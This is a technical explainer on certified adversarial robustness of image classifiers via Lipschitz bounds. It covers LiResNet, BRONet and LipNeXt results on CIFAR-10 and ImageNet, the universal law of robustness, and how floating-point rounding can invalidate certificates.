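The network computes its scores in a single forward pass, so the certificate requires almost no extra computation. Unlike a randomized smoothing certificate, it also applies to the network's own prediction.

Researchers usually test these networks at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, which requires a margin of 0.2 when L = 1. A change of that length can move one pixel value by 36 levels, or 1,296 values by one level each. The 1,296 values make up 42% of a CIFAR-10 image but less than 1% of an ImageNet image.

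### Why ordinary deep networks get no useful radius

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a general network is NP-hard. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives an upper bound, but the bound grows quickly with depth. If each of fifty layers may stretch its input by a factor of 1.5, the bound is

$$1.5^{50}\approx 6\times10^{8}.$$

Even a lead of 10 then gives a certified radius of only about 10⁻⁸.

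The network's true constant may be far smaller than the product of its layers' constants. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every distance unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4. The product equals the true constant only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most.

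ResNet's shortcuts cause a similar problem. If the layers inside a block have constant K, the block x + g(x) has a constant of at most 1 + K. With K = 1, the bound doubles at every block and reaches 65,536 after the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, point out that 1 + K is exact only when the block's output points the same way as its input, which is unlikely in a space with many dimensions. Two perpendicular changes of equal length add up to 1.41 times that length rather than twice, but we can't assume they are perpendicular when computing a certificate.

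### LiResNet

Hu and colleagues changed the residual block so that they could calculate its Lipschitz constant directly. In their Linear ResNet, or LiResNet, each shortcut skips a single convolution, and the activation function is applied after the addition. The block x + Conv(x) is then itself a convolution, with the same weights as Conv except that 1 is added to the central weight connecting each channel to itself. The constant of this combined convolution replaces the loose bound 1 + K.

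LiResNet's layers can still amplify changes in their input, but the training loss penalises this. For each image, the loss raises each wrong class's score by the largest gain a permitted change to the image could produce, up to a tie with the correct class. To reduce the loss, training has to lower the network's Lipschitz constant or widen the margins between the correct class's score and the others.

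Hu and colleagues trained three designs with this loss at different depths. The table gives their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 36/255.

| Blocks | Plain convolutional network | Ordinary residual blocks | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| 18 | Training failed | 60.1% | 66.6% |

Only LiResNet improved with depth. Ordinary residual blocks let He and colleagues train much deeper networks, but under this kind of certification, networks built from them did worse than plain convolutions at six blocks and gained nothing from extra layers.

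A larger LiResNet gave the first deterministic certificates on ImageNet, with 45.6% clean accuracy and 35.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. Certifying all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute, compared with 110 seconds for each image in Cohen and colleagues' smoothing experiments. The method does not apply directly to transformers, because standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Hu and colleagues tried replacements with a finite constant, but none matched LiResNet.

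### Orthogonal layers and BRONet

An orthogonal matrix W, such as a rotation or reflection, preserves the length of every vector, so ‖Wx‖ = ‖x‖. A stack of any number of orthogonal layers therefore has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, and the product bound is tight.

Dividing an ordinary matrix by its largest stretch would also keep the bound at 1, but the matrix would then shrink changes in other directions, which orthogonal layers avoid. If each layer shrinks the difference between two classes by a tenth, only about 0.5% of it remains after fifty layers, and the margin almost disappears.

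The activation function matters for the same reason. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, but it maps both −1 and −4 to zero, erasing the difference between them. Lipschitz networks often use MaxMin instead, which puts each pair of values in descending order. It turns (2, 5) into (5, 2) and loses only the original order.

BRONet, the network in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, builds its orthogonal matrices with the formula

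$$W=I-2V(V^{\mathsf T}V)^{-1}V^{\mathsf T}.$$

W stays orthogonal however training changes V. If V has a single column, W is a reflection across the hyperplane perpendicular to that column. Making each filter orthogonal does not make a convolution orthogonal, so BRONet applies a Fourier transform, which turns the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency, and uses the formula on each matrix. Some earlier orthogonal layers relied on repeated approximation, and a layer that is only approximately orthogonal may stretch its input and invalidate the certificate.

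A network that can't stretch distances can't give every image a large margin. BRONet's loss function gives less weight to images that already have a comfortable margin, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the others.

The new loss helped more than the new layers. On ImageNet, the loss raised a LiResNet's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%. A different pooling step then raised it to 37.1%, and the orthogonal convolutions raised it to 37.6%. Adding two million generated images to the training set raised BRONet's certified accuracy to 40.7%, a larger gain than the other three changes combined.

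### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt*, an ICLR 2026 paper, removes convolutions altogether. It proves that a filter acting on a single channel, with the picture's edges wrapped around, preserves length only if exactly one of its weights is non-zero and that weight is 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the picture and perhaps reverse its sign. (BRONet's convolutions can do more because they mix channels.)

LipNeXt therefore uses shifts to combine information from neighbouring positions. Each block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, moves a sixteenth of them by one position in each of four directions, and mixes them again. Without the shifts, the network could not combine this information, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

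An ordinary training step would make the matrices non-orthogonal, so LipNeXt instead multiplies each matrix by a small rotation. Because the steps are small, it can use a quick approximation of the rotation. After every pass through the data, it replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error. A billion-parameter LipNeXt takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight graphics cards, less than the 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet.

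The table compares the three designs on ImageNet. The networks for the two radii were trained separately. The LiResNet results at radius 1 come from *LipNeXt*, which lists that network with 51 million parameters instead of 86 million.

| Network | Parameters | Clean, for 36/255 | Certified, 36/255 | Clean, for 1 | Certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 86 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
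| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| BRONet, generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | Not reported | Not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt gains more in clean accuracy than in certified accuracy at 36/255. Its certified accuracy there is only half a point higher than the BRONet trained with generated images, although LipNeXt has more than 20 times as many parameters. LipNeXt did not use generated images on ImageNet, so it may have room to improve.

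At radius 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 8.2 points higher than LiResNet's but well below the 37% of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ResNet-50, whose certificates are statistical.

To study scaling, the researchers trained LipNeXt on 400 ImageNet classes and measured certified accuracy at radius 1. With 32 layers, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, and every doubling of the parameters added 1.6 to 2.0 points. Adding layers stopped helping sooner. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 64 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.9%, but 128 layers gave 26.8%.

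On the full 1,000 classes, doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1. If every further doubling added as much, it would need more than four trillion parameters to reach 37%. Two networks are far too few for a reliable forecast, but increasing size alone looks like an inefficient way to reach that figure.

### CIFAR-10 with and without generated images

Generated images make a larger difference on CIFAR-10. The second group of networks in the table trained on about four million of them.

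| Network | Clean | ℓ2 36/255 | ℓ2 72/255 | ℓ2 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet, 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| *With generated images* | | | | |
| LiResNet, 83 million | 87.0% | 78.1% | 66.1% | 53.1% |
| BRONet, 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
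| LipNeXt, 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The smallest LipNeXt is about the size of BRONet and beats it by 0.6 points at 36/255 and 3.4 points at 108/255, so LipNeXt's advantage does not come only from size. When trained without generated images, the larger LipNeXt was more accurate on clean pictures but less robust at the two larger radii. The paper attributes this to robust overfitting, which also affects adversarial training. Among models trained without generated images, an older design, AOL, has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 (49.0%), but its clean accuracy is 71.6%.

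Training with generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 points at a radius of 36/255 and 12 points at 108/255. These gains are much larger than the differences between the architectures. The best LipNeXt has 92.7% clean accuracy, about two points below the undefended WRN-28-10, so a guarantee at a small radius no longer requires giving up much clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

LipNeXt has neither convolutions nor ordinary residual blocks. Its results show what Lipschitz certificates can achieve on these datasets, but they provide no guarantee for a standard ResNet, Inception or VGG network.

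### Why a smooth fit may need more parameters

Larger networks may do better partly because of a limit on how smoothly a small model can fit noisy data. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered a model with p parameters and n training examples of d values each. Up to constants and logarithms, a model that fits the training data better than the noise in the labels should allow has

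$$L\gtrsim\gamma\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where γ is the amount by which its training error falls below the noise level.

To get below the noise level, the model has to match random errors in the labels. Bubeck and Sellke assume isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function takes almost the same value at almost every input when d is large. Such a function has little room to follow the noise. For one fixed function, the chance of a sufficient match is at most about

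$$2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\gamma^2nd}{10^4\,c\,L^2}\Big),$$

where c depends on the distribution of the inputs. A model with more parameters can represent more functions, and their number grows exponentially with p. One of them is likely to match the noise only if p is large enough to offset the exponent, and solving for L gives the bound.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the result to distributions without this property. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers models with several outputs, such as one score per class.

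Roughly n parameters are enough to fit n examples, but a smooth fit takes about nd, where d is the input dimension. For ImageNet, these counts are 1.3 million and 190 billion. The larger count is not a threshold, because the explicit version of the theorem in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* divides the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L by 512. For a network with LiResNet's 86 million parameters, setting γ and c to 1 and ignoring the logarithms gives L ≥ 0.09, which is a very weak restriction. The number of pixels may also overstate d, because neighbouring pixels are similar.

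The theorem does not imply that a large network will be smooth. VGG-16, for example, has 138 million parameters and almost no robustness after ordinary training. The theorem also does not cover a network that does not fit the noisy labels, and such a network can be both small and smooth. Finally, L measures the steepest slope anywhere, while robustness at one image depends only on the slope near that image.

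LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant can't exceed 1, so too few parameters would cause errors and narrow margins rather than a higher constant. The scaling results are consistent with this explanation, but larger networks usually do better anyway, so the results don't show that the theorem explains the gain.

### Certificates that fail because of rounding

These certificates assume the network calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round almost every result. Rounding can change a score by a fixed amount however close two images are, so the network that actually runs has no Lipschitz constant.

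Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates from a formally verified program that does its own calculations exactly. The three networks used dense layers and ReLU, on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. The search started from a test image, crossed the decision boundary and repeatedly halved the distance back. It found 30 counterexamples for each network.

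| Number format | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4×10⁻⁴ to 9×10⁻³ |
| 32-bit | 4×10⁻⁸ to 2×10⁻⁶ |
| 64-bit | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5×10⁻¹⁵ |

In the usual 32-bit format, the failures are far too small to matter for images. Murray then used an attack to search for ordinary 8-bit images that would refute a certificate at the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, and found none for these networks.

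The result changed when an adversary could set the weights. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. With exact numbers, the two changes almost cancel. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes much of the detail in the original values. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false at the standard radius. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates for the clothing network and 370 for the CIFAR-10 network, or 7.9% of that network's certificates.

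Murray's repair requires a larger margin. For each rival class, the certificate is valid only if

$$\hat m(x)-L\varepsilon-\big(E_{\text{ctr}}+E_{\text{ball}}\big)>0 .$$

Here m̂(x) is the computed margin and L is the Lipschitz constant of that margin, so the formula needs no √2. E_ctr bounds the rounding error at the original image, and E_ball bounds it at every image within ε of the original. The program computes these bounds layer by layer and checks that no number becomes too large for the format. It rejected every false certificate in Murray's tests, but it certified none of the images for the altered networks.

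The repair reduces certified accuracy only slightly for two of the three original networks. The table gives this accuracy at 32 bits. The last column uses tighter limits on rounding error, based on measurements from a 64-bit run.

| Network and radius | Assuming exact numbers | With rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
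| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The CIFAR-10 network loses more because its image vectors are 207 times as long as the radius. Rounding error grows with the length of the image vector, while the margin needed for the certificate grows with the radius. For ImageNet images of similar brightness and a radius of 36/255, the ratio would be about 1,450, so the repair could cause an even larger loss.

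The Lipschitz constant can also be wrong. LiResNet estimates how much each layer can stretch its input with the power method, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small a constant and too large a certified radius. Murray uses a method that approaches the true value from above and accounts for its own rounding errors. This took 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with tens of hours in exact arithmetic.

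Murray's program handles only dense ReLU networks. Zero-padded convolutions probably fit the existing theory, but residual connections would need another error term. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds eight times more coarsely than the one in Murray's tests. A LipNeXt certificate that assumes exact arithmetic would be much less reliable if the deployed network also ran in bfloat16.
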